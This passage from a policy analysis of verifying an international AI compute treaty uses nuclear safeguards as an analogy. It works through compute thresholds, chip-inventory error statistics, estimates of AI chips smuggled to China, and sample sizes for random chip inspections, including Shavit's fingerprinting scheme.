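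The most damaging objection concerned undeclared sites. Until the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on material that states had declared. Iraq meanwhile ran a large secret weapons programme, partly near sites the agency was inspecting. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that this older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although each of these weapons programmes was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. A 90% chance of detecting a theft from a declared store offers little protection if the state can make plutonium at an undeclared site.

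The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which states declare more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors wider access. Baker finds no known major failure where it applies. That is encouraging, but few attempts to cheat under it are known, and an undiscovered programme would not appear in the record. The US National Academies conclude that safeguards like the IAEA's should detect any significant diversion from declared stocks, and separately estimate roughly how large a secret stock or production line could go unnoticed.

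The protocol also creates a new risk. Once the IAEA concludes that a state has no undeclared activities, it can inspect the declared ones less often. In Nuclear Policy 101's example, visits to ordinary power reactors fall from four a year to one. If the conclusion is wrong, a state with a secret site also gets fewer inspections at its declared sites.

### A significant quantity of compute

By analogy, a significant quantity of compute would be roughly the amount that might let a state train a forbidden model. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that data centres report their chips and other hardware, much as nuclear plants submit inventory lists. She rates the feasibility of this as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such reports. Even with complete lists, the verifier would need to know how many missing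 chips matter.

Compute is harder to express as a single quantity than plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium is about one bomb's worth however fast the state works, but the number of chips needed for a training run depends on how long they run. By the earlier arithmetic, 10^24 FLOP takes about 1,000 chip-months, which could be 1,000 H100s for a month or 83 for a year. A treaty would therefore have to state the quantity in FLOP or chip-months, or give both a number of chips and a period. Chips can also be reused, whereas a kilogram of plutonium can go into only one bomb. A state that hides 83 H100s can perform another 10^24 FLOP the following year.

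The strictest detailed proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The table compares these limits with the two domestic thresholds mentioned earlier, which trigger extra regulation but no ban.

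| Threshold | Training compute | H100e needed for a year-long run |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | About 1 |
| Ban, Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 83 |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 830 |
| Former US reporting rule | 10^26 FLOP | 8,300 |

The draft treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many companies and universities that train nothing near the frontier. At the rate assumed above, a cluster of 16 would pass the monitoring threshold in under three weeks but would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. With the faster 8-bit arithmetic that some developers now use, and 50% efficiency, it would need about two years. To reach 10^24 FLOP in a month at the slower rate, a violator would have to combine 63 clusters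 of this size.

Rules that cover only frontier training would allow far more compute. Baker considers rules for industrial-scale training on thousands of specialised chips but names no exact threshold. Even 2,000 H100s running for three months would perform 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is six times the limit in the draft treaty and more than the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

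Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high is much worse than setting it too low. But low limits are harder to verify. To have the same chance of detecting 83 missing chips as 8,300, the verifier needs a random sample roughly a hundred times as large. A frontier-only rule is much easier to verify, but it protects only while dangerous training still takes thousands of chips.

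### Why the threshold drifts

The IAEA's significant quantities and conversion times were the same in 2022 as in 2001. They may be wrong, but they go out of date slowly because the nuclear properties of plutonium are fixed. Better weapon designs can reduce the amount of material needed, but even critics of the significant quantities ask for only about an eightfold reduction.

Scher and colleagues describe algorithmic progress in AI as rapid, and it could bring a change of that size in the first years of a treaty. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, it would fall eightfold in less than two years. If 830 H100s can train a model in a year today, about 31 could train an equally capable one in the same time three years from now.

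A limit set in H100e stays the same as chips improve, but a violator needs fewer chips to reach it. About seven B200s are now enough to reach 16 H100e. For a violation of the same size, the verifier therefore has fewer chips to count and probably less electricity use to detect.

One remedy is to lower the threshold over time. Baker recommends updating any compute threshold so that it continues to cover high-risk development as algorithms improve, and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow changes after it takes effect. But the United States and China would initially run the treaty's governing council, and either might resist a change that hurt it more than its rival. A lower threshold would also cover clusters that had been legal and unmonitored, and the verifier would have to find them.

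The draft treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, which should slow the drift if the restrictions work. If they failed completely and the compute requirement kept falling by two-thirds a year, the 16-chip limit would soon be too loose. A 16-chip cluster can perform about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, roughly a fifth of the training ban's 10^24 FLOP threshold. After 18 months of drift, a year of computing on that cluster would be enough to train a model that matches one requiring 10^24 FLOP today.

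A verifier could allow for this by starting with a very low threshold, but only if its records were accurate enough. In a declared stock of a million H100s, 83 chips are less than one in 10,000, and ordinary breakdowns and clerical errors could easily account for more than that.

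## Errors in chip inventories and the smallest detectable diversion

The records of any large stock of plutonium or chips differ slightly from the actual stock, even when nobody has stolen anything. Nuclear inspectors therefore test whether the gap is larger than honest errors would produce. The same test gives the smallest number of missing chips that a verifier could expect to notice.

### The inventory difference test

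The inspector starts from what a site held at its last stocktaking, works out what it should hold now, and subtracts what is actually there:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − losses − closing stock

Suppose a store opens the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 90 kg, loses 2 kg to waste and closes with 405 kg. The inventory difference is 400 + 100 − 90 − 2 − 405 = 3 kg. Somebody may have taken the 3 kg, or the difference may come from measurement error, which affects every figure in the sum.

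The typical size of the combined error is its standard error, sigma. Independent errors partly cancel, so the inspector calculates sigma by adding the squares of their standard errors and taking the square root. If the opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock each have a standard error of 1 kg, and the figure for losses is nearly exact, sigma is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 kg. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, the inventory difference is within 2 kg of zero about two-thirds of the time.

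The inspector next chooses a false alarm probability, alpha, and sets an alarm line that an honest store would cross only that often. For an alpha of 5%, the line is 1.645 sigma above zero, or 3.3 kg here, so a difference of 3 kg raises no alarm. If someone has removed an amount M, the bell curve keeps its width but its centre moves from zero to M. The inspector misses the removal whenever errors push the difference back below the line. To keep the probability of a miss, beta, down to 10%, M has to lie a further 1.282 sigma above the line. The smallest detectable diversion is therefore

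M = (z for 1 − alpha + z for 1 − beta) × sigma = (1.645 + 1.282) × sigma ≈ 2.9 sigma,

where z for a given probability is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. In the example, M is 5.9 kg. A thief who took 3.3 kg would have an even chance of setting off the alarm. Other choices of alpha and beta give other multiples of sigma.

| Detection probability | With 5% false alarms | With 1% false alarms |
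|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.9 sigma | 3.6 sigma |
| 50% | 1.6 sigma | 2.3 sigma |
| 20% | 0.8 sigma | 1.5 sigma |

These choices change the answer by a factor of less than five. Sigma matters far more because it can differ by a factor of thousands from one stock to another.

### One bomb's worth at Rokkasho

Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year, which would yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium. For plants of this kind, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% of the plutonium that passes through, or 80 kg at Rokkasho. The smallest detectable diversion is therefore about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities. Taking 8 kg over the year would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. Detecting 8 kg with 90% probability would require a standard error of 2.7 kg, or 0.03% of throughput.

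More frequent stocktaking helps somewhat. In one month the plant would process about 670 kg, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg and the smallest detectable diversion is about 20 kg, still more than two bombs' worth. Over a year, the monthly errors partly cancel if they are independent, but they add up to 80 kg again if a badly calibrated instrument reads 1% high every month.

In January 2003, officials announced that an older Japanese plant, at Tokai, was 206 kg short of plutonium after 25 years of operation, about 3% of the amount they had expected. By April they had cut the unexplained amount to 59 kg by allowing for radioactive decay and for plutonium that had left with the waste. Much of the original gap came from a poor estimate of how much plutonium should have been there, and it is also difficult to estimate how many chips there should be.

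### Easy to count, hard to total

Chips come in whole numbers and carry serial numbers, so counting them produces very little error. Suppose 100 entries in a declaration of a million chips are wrong, and each error is as likely to add a chip as to omit one. The errors mostly cancel, so the error in the total has a standard deviation of 10 chips, and the smallest detectable diversion is about 30 chips.

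Broken chips are a bigger source of error. If 3% of the million chips fail in a year and the operator throws them away, the verifier can only estimate how many failed from the usual failure rate. An error of half a percentage point in that rate is 5,000 chips. If sigma is 5,000 chips, the smallest detectable diversion is nearly 15,000, well above the 8,300 needed for a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP. If the operator keeps the failed chips so that inspectors can count them, most of this error disappears.

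But the test compares two dates, so it can't detect a chip that the state hid before the first date, because that chip is missing from both the opening and the closing stock. To detect it, the verifier needs an independent estimate of how many chips the state had when the agreement began. This baseline is the number of chips the state made, plus those it imported legally or illegally, minus those it resold abroad or scrapped. Nearly all the uncertainty about the number of chips comes from these figures.

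Even legal chip holdings are hard to count accurately from public data. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, corrected its figures on who owns the world's AI chips. It had failed to subtract the cloud company Oracle's chips from a residual category, which inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%.

Chinese production is even less certain. According to *The H20 Problem*, by the US think tank IFP, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese firms' AI efforts. A die is the piece of silicon that does a chip's computing, and some AI chips contain two. If an analyst misjudges the share of these dies that ended up in working chips by five percentage points, the estimate is off by 150,000 dies. IFP adds that Huawei stockpiled dies and memory before export controls took effect, so chips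 can appear long after their parts were made.

Bloomberg's reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The inventory difference would be about 50,000 whether the uncatalogued processors had gone to China, were in storage, or were somewhere Nvidia did not look.

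### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling is now the largest uncertainty in China's baseline. Allen said in written testimony to the House science committee that people in the industry had told him of large-scale H100 smuggling by early 2024. Reporters later interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

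The fullest public estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), which gives a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's, or about as much as xAI, a leading US developer, had at the time. By the same accounting, the low end would be about a fifth of China's total and the high end more than half. The estimate excludes chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent over the internet, which US rules generally allow.

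A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both points.

The diversion model starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of this total. In one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The model therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate.

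A short calculation comes close to the model's result. The midpoints of those ranges are about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed, and the smaller cases add 30,000. Eighty per cent of the total is about 153,000. The last step is to divide this figure by the share of smuggling that investigators have exposed, which is unknown.

| Assumed share of smuggling exposed | Total smuggled, by this calculation |
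|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI used a median of 25% for the share of illicit shipments exposed, influenced by estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. The main text gives the range as 10% to 80%, while a footnote has 10% to 60%. The full simulation produced a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so this assumption accounts for most of the interval's width. The share exposed also differs from a verifier's detection probability, because investigators who catch a repeat offender often learn about earlier shipments when it is too late to stop them.

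The resale model multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors that year, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. The midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, which multiply to 120,000 chips. Some buyers import chips without a vendor, so the model assumes that vendors handle 82% of the trade, which raises the year's total to about 145,000. For 2025 the range for the number of vendors is wider, because fewer reporters counted them. The model also assumes larger sales between April and July, when smugglers brought in over $1 billion worth of chips, according to the *Financial Times*. The median for the whole period is 700,000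 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

To combine the models, Epoch AI averaged random draws from each, giving the diversion model more weight. The low end of the resulting interval, 290,000, is higher than that of either model. Averaging narrows an interval like this when the models' errors are independent, but these models share some evidence. Five sellers appear in both, and nobody knows how many of the servers in the *Financial Times* investigation came from the Supermicro scheme. The combined interval is probably too narrow, and a cautious verifier might plan for the resale model's 2.3 million.

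Two earlier estimates are lower, though the intervals overlap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the flow for 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, extended that estimate to 2025.

| H100e smuggled (90% interval) | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
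| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates are closer when measured in chips, at 378,000 and 466,000 for the two years. Much of the remaining difference comes from the assumed mix of chips, since Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved more of the newer and faster models. The agreement is weaker support than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and the resale model uses the CNAS method. Some of the underlying evidence is also thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

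In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to roughly 180,000 H100e at the value per H100e in the Supermicro case. It may include chips already covered by the April estimate, so adding the two could count some chips twice. The same month, C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total. That is less than half a per cent of the gap in the Malaysian figures, so a verifier who traced shipments one by one would probably get a very poor estimate of the total diverted.

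### What the interval means for a verifier

A crude calculation treats the smuggling interval as a measurement error. A 90% interval on a bell curve is 3.29 sigma wide, which gives

sigma = (1,600,000 − 290,000) / 3.29 ≈ 400,000 H100e,

and a smallest detectable diversion of about 1.2 million H100e. That is nearly twice the median estimate of everything smuggled, and about 140 times what a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP needs. If smugglers really had brought in 660,000 H100e and China declared none of them, the test would have only an even chance of raising an alarm.

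A bell curve fits the estimate badly, however. A curve centred on 660,000 with a standard deviation of 400,000 implies a 5% chance that the number of smuggled chips was negative. The actual interval is skewed, with a low end just under half the median and a high end about 2.4 times the median.

Based on the interval, the verifier would be 95% sure that China was hiding smuggled chips only if China declared fewer than about 290,000 of them. If the true number is 660,000, China could hide 370,000 without reaching that level of suspicion. If it is 1.6 million, China could hide 1.3 million, and if it is 290,000, none. The interval therefore does not yield a single smallest detectable diversion, because the amount China could hide depends on the true number, which the verifier is trying to estimate.

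A laboratory finds the error of its scales by weighing a known mass many times, and a 5% false alarm probability then predicts how often weighing errors will mislead an inspector. The error in the smuggling estimate has not been measured this way, because nobody has run a test with a known number of smuggled chips. Its interval is a group of analysts' judgment, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, and another group could reasonably choose a different one. Collecting more cases would not average the error away, because the model divides all of them by the same guess about the share of smuggling that is exposed.

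An honest government could also fail the test. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, and the government may not know who has them all. If China declared 200,000 H100e less than a foreign estimate, the cause could be concealment, poor domestic records or an error in the estimate, so the gap alone would not prove cheating.

### The diversion estimate in "Plan A"

Past smuggling shows how many chips evaded export controls, but a state preparing to cheat on a treaty would have to hide chips from a much more thorough search. The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has estimated how many chips such a state could hide. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to locate nearly all AI chips and slow AI development. *AI 2040* calls this scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

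In the scenario described in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, the baseline inventory starts with declarations from companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e. Within a year, it covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100e. About 1% of sales remain untraced, mainly because smugglers kept no record of their customers and owners scrapped old chips. Satellite images then help locate half of the untraced chips, and the governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

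Those figures imply a world stock of about 280 million H100e, so the last 0.5% is 1.4 million. The reporting threshold is also fairly loose, since by the earlier arithmetic 2,800 H100e can perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, more than 30 times the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes an estimate from a supplement on covert projects. If China began a competent diversion a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) by the time the deal started, "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". That is between 280,000 and 3.9 million H100e in a world stock of 280 million, and the same reader gives the median as 1.5 million.

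The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that China gets only one year's head start. An earlier start would presumably allow a larger diversion, since records of old sales are harder to reconstruct and fewer people would be watching. "Unambiguous evidence" is also a high standard, and a verifier willing to act on weaker signs would discover smaller diversions. One of the project's members replied to the reader that the median is "before accounting for detection", so it describes what China might have at the start of the deal and excludes the chance that somebody finds it later.

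The range has led to some confusion about how complete the accounts would be. In *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, says that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% is close to the top of the 80% interval, so his figure is better read as a pessimistic case than as the central estimate. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. The share accounted for would still depend on owners declaring it.

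AI Futures Project reports that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that further work could significantly improve the analysis. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that the plan requires no trust, arguing that each side would still have to trust the other's baseline declaration. His objection has merit, because if a state hides chips before the first count, later counts will still match its declaration. Production and sales records give the other side a partial, independent way to check the declaration, but only where those records are complete.

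Experience with chip smuggling gives some reason to think that Plan A's range of 0.1% to 1.4% is too low. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between about 1% and 7% of the world's compute to China while the United States was trying to prevent it. The low end of that estimate is near the top of Plan A's range. The two figures measure different things, though. Many smuggled chips are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres, whose owners could declare them under an amnesty. Plan A also assumes Chinese cooperation, inspectors on both sides and, in Alexander's account, an American government that makes only good choices. Its range seems plausible for a system that works as designed, but optimistic for one run by the agencies that enforce export controls today.

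### Reducing sigma

Independent errors combine through their squares, so the largest one dominates. Suppose that the errors in China's baseline are 400,000 H100e for smuggling, 150,000 for domestic production and 50,000 for scrapped chips. Together they give a sigma of about 430,000 and a smallest detectable diversion of nearly 1.3 million. Perfect records of Chinese production would reduce the smallest detectable diversion only to about 1.2 million. Cutting the smuggling error to 100,000 instead would reduce it to about 550,000.

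Unique identifiers let the verifier compare lists instead of totals. If a site has lost 100 chips and acquired 100 that it never declared, its total is correct, but the lists show 200 discrepancies. Identifiers also let investigators follow a chip through each sale, which might reduce the error from smuggling. The labels have to be genuine, however, and Allen cites reporting that smugglers have falsified serial numbers on servers. If 1% of the labels in a stock of a million chips are false, a perfect count of labels is wrong by 10,000 chips. An identifier that a chip stores internally and can prove cryptographically would be harder to fake than a sticker, provided nobody can extract the chip's secret key.

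Production records can reduce errors in the inventory by providing separate estimates of how many chips were made. An AI chip needs a processor die, stacks of fast memory and a specialised package to join them, often from different companies. Suppose the die maker's records and the memory maker's records each give an estimate of the number of finished chips with a standard error of 100,000. If their errors are independent, the average of the two estimates has a standard error of about 71,000. The second set of records adds no information if both companies relied on the same customer's figures. New chips are much easier to count than old ones, because inspectors at the factory can record each chip before anyone can resell it.

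A declared baseline commits a state to a list of its chips, so a single confirmed chip that is not on the list is evidence of a violation, or at least of a serious mistake, whatever the value of sigma. The INF Treaty's ban on a whole class of missiles similarly made a single confirmed missile evidence of a violation. After the declaration, the verifier can run the ordinary inventory test from one count to the next, accounting only for new production, sales and breakdowns. For a million chips, that could reduce the smallest detectable diversion from hundreds of thousands to hundreds or less. This improvement applies only to chips on the list. To find chips that the state left off the original list, the verifier would need other methods, such as looking for the sites that house them.

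### Why a percentage can mislead

Based on Epoch AI's shares, 1% of the world's stock was about 220,000 H100e at the end of 2025. If the stock grew to 280 million H100e, 1% would be 2.8 million. To keep the unexplained amount at 220,000, the verifier would have to account for 99.92% of the larger stock.

The percentage of chips accounted for can also rise just because the total stock grows. In Plan A, the world's stock reaches 60 billion H100e by 2034. If China hid 1.5 million H100e in 2029 and inspectors tracked every chip made afterwards, the hidden share would fall from about 0.5% to 0.0025% by 2034, even if inspectors found none of the hidden chips.

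Whether that makes the hidden chips less dangerous depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Plan A relies on monitored projects staying ahead of any covert one by having far more compute, so the hidden share matters. A treaty that bans training above a fixed number of operations does not benefit from growth, because 1.5 million H100e could exceed the limit just as easily in 2034 as in 2029.

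## How many chips must be inspected at random

A verifier can test a declaration by picking serial numbers from it at random and asking to see those chips. For a list of a million chips, this may take a few hundred checks or tens of thousands, depending mainly on how many bad chips would count as a violation.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose a list contains N chips, of which d are bad, meaning that they are missing or have done forbidden work. An inspector checks n chips, drawn at random without picking any chip twice. The inspector finds nothing only if all d bad chips are among the N − n left out of the sample. One bad chip is left out with probability (N − n)/N. It then fills one of the places outside the sample, so the next bad chip is left out with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance of missing them all is

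(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with d factors.

For a sample of 100 from the earlier list of 1,000 chips, ten of them bad, this gives a 65.3% chance of finding at least one bad chip, compared with 65.1% by the shortcut.

When d is small compared with N, every factor is close to 1 − n/N. The probability of a miss, beta, is then about (1 − n/N)^d, and solving for n gives

n ≈ N × (1 − beta^(1/d)).

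The IAEA (1982) derives this formula in its statistical manual and applies it to a fuel plant with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. A state would have to empty 75 of them to obtain 1,500 kg. To limit the chance of missing all 75 to 5%, inspectors need to check 470 containers.

If 10,000 of a million chips are bad and the chance of a miss is again 5%, the formula gives 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10,000)), or about 300 chips to inspect. The table shows how this number changes as the list grows.

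| Chips on the list | Sample if 1% are bad | Sample if 10,000 are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 | 30 |
| 1 million | 300 | 300 |
| 10 million | 300 | 2,996 |
| 100 million | 300 | 29,953 |

For a given fraction of noncompliant chips, the total number on the list hardly affects how many must be inspected. A 95% chance of finding at least one noncompliant chip requires about 3 divided by that fraction, or about 300 inspections if the fraction is 1% and 3,000 if it is 0.1%. The 3 becomes 2.3 for a 90% chance and 4.6 for a 99% chance.

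But a treaty limit is more likely to correspond to a fixed number of chips, so the sample has to grow with the list. For a list of a million chips, 300 checks are enough only if a violation takes at least 10,000 chips. Inspectors would have to check about 35,500 chips if 83 were missing, the number that could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, and 950,000 if only one were missing.

The formula slightly overstates the required sample size. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, compared it with the exact calculation at a fuel plant and found that the exact method required fewer checks. The difference is negligible for large lists of chips with few bad ones. In the example above, the exact sample size is 299.

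Inspectors can have chips sent to them instead of travelling to the site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to send in those chips at short notice. The bureau would check each chip and return it, and could lend a replacement in the meantime. If a chip did not arrive in time, the bureau would investigate or inspect the site. The proposal is meant to catch smuggling, but a treaty verifier could use the same procedure. At the 3% yearly failure rate assumed earlier, operators of a million chips already replace 30,000 a year. One round of 300 requests would add 1% to that number.

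### When inspectors fail to recognise a bad chip

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every bad chip they check. Huber drops this assumption in his plan for finding nuclear warheads among satellites. He calls the chance of recognising a warhead kappa. A bad item is caught only if it is in the sample, with probability n/N, and the inspector recognises it, with probability kappa. The chance that a whole campaign finds nothing is therefore about

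(1 − kappa × n/N)^d.

With a tenth of the satellites sampled, a kappa of 0.9 and five warheads, this is 0.91^5 = 0.624, which gives the 37% chance of discovery mentioned earlier. Only the product of kappa and the sampled share matters, so a verifier can make up for poor recognition by checking more items. In the million-chip example, inspectors who recognise 80% of bad chips need to sample 375, and those who recognise half need to sample 600.

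If inspectors miss one bad chip in five, a larger sample can compensate only if the misses are independent of each other. If there is instead a 20% chance that their method cannot detect the violator's type of tampering at all, the detection probability cannot exceed 80%, even if they check every chip on the list. A verifier who reports a recognition probability of 80% should say which kind of failure accounts for the other 20%.

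Whether inspectors recognize a violation may also depend on how the violator spreads it. According to Lee and colleagues, the IAEA plans separately for a few items missing most of their material, more items missing part of it, and many items missing only a little each. Detecting smaller amounts per item requires more precise instruments. A state could likewise misuse a few chips full time or many chips for a short time each.

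Confidence that a state is complying also depends on how likely cheating seemed before the inspection, so a 95% detection probability does not always give 95% confidence. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has 10,000 bad chips and a 50% chance that it has none. If the verifier inspects a sample with a 95% chance of detecting the bad chips and finds none, the probability of cheating falls to about 5%. If the verifier had started at 10%, it would fall to about 0.6%. Huber assumes that every possible number of warheads is equally likely beforehand. He calculates that a clean inspection of a tenth of the satellites would then give only 43% confidence that there are no more than five warheads. He suggests that the 37% risk of discovery may still be enough to deter a state from deploying five.

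### Shavit's formula for catching a training run

A chip that took part in a forbidden training run looks like any other, so Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (named after a 2022 language model), proposed that chips keep a record of their work. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model in its memory and store a short fingerprint of the copy. The operator would have to keep records of each training run and show that these records account for the fingerprints. An inspector who found a fingerprint from a forbidden run on even one chip would have evidence of a violation. The inspector would also check the chip for tampering.

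Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample in each round:

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − H/(a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))) × T_m/T

The symbols have the following meanings and, in one row of his table, the following values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Size of the training run | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| a | Operations one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP |
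| T | Length of the run | 30 days |
| T_m | Time between rounds of sampling | 30 days |
| C | Chips on the list | 10 million |
| f | Average fingerprints per chip per day | 0.1 |
| p | Detection probability | 90% |
| s | Chips to sample in each round | To be calculated |

The run would take one chip H/a, or about 114,600 days. To finish in 30 days, it needs 3,819 chips, which is 0.038% of the list. Each chip stores an average of three fingerprints in that time. Because the fingerprints are stored at random moments, the chance that a chip stores none is e^(−3), or 5%, so about 95% of these chips contain evidence. Checking one chip at random therefore has a probability of 0.000382 × 0.95 = 0.000363 of finding evidence.

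As before, the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of at least one success is ln(0.1)/ln(1 − 0.000363), or about 6,340. The last factor, T_m/T, is 1 because the run lasts exactly one round. With just over 12 rounds a year, inspectors need about 77,000 samples a year, which matches Shavit's table.

Shavit assumed faster chips when he estimated how many inspectors would be needed. If each chip did three times as much work as an H100 and the list still contained ten million, the run would use a third as many chips and the inspectors would need three times as many samples, about 232,000 a year. He also assumed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners sent them to a central site. That comes to 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

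A violator would gain little by training more slowly. A run on 382 chips for 300 days instead of 3,819 chips for 30 would be a tenth as likely to be detected in each monthly check, but would go through ten checks. Shavit found that stretching out a run never reduces the detection probability by more than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely. If the violator used 38,190 chips for three days each, only 26% of them would contain a fingerprint, but that would still be 2.7 times as many chips with evidence as in the 30-day run.

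The 90% chance of detection is guaranteed only for runs of at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint incriminates the operator only if the chip stored it after the run passed the limit. For a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier therefore has to set the limit at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which doubles the sample. Detection can also come up to a month after the run ends, which may be too late for a response. To catch a run in progress, Shavit suggests lowering the limit further and sampling continuously.

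### What has changed since 2023

When Shavit wrote, ten million chips was more than five times the world's 2022 stock, and a run of 10^25 FLOP was still a projection. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of them were operating. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 1.74 million H100e. At 40% efficiency, those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about four hours.

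The next table repeats Shavit's calculation for a stock of 20 million H100e and for the roughly 280 million that Plan A implies for 2029, with his other assumptions unchanged.

| Run to catch | Samples a year, 20 million H100e | Samples a year, 280 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 million | 21 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 153,000 | 2.1 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 15,300 | 214,000 |

If each inspector makes 1,000 checks, 153 inspectors could look for runs of 10^25 FLOP today, but the same task would take more than 2,000 inspectors in Plan A's world. Checking compliance with the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would take about 1,500 inspectors today. Sampling remains practical only if the limit rises with the number of chips, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

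Replacing H100s with faster chips does not change these figures. A run needs fewer of the faster chips, but the same total computing power also requires fewer chips, so the run still uses the same fraction of the total.

Other assumptions affect the sample size more. Shavit assumed that the violator uses every chip at its full speed, so the run needs as few chips as possible. At 40% efficiency, the run needs 2.5 times as many chips, which divides the number of samples inspectors need by 2.5. Shavit also counted 16-bit operations, whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit operations because major developers now train with them. An H100 performs those about twice as fast, so the run needs half as many chips and the sample doubles. Halving the limit to make sure of catching runs of 10^25 FLOP doubles the sample again. Together, these changes raise the 153,000 samples to about 245,000, which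 is close to Shavit's 232,000 only by coincidence.

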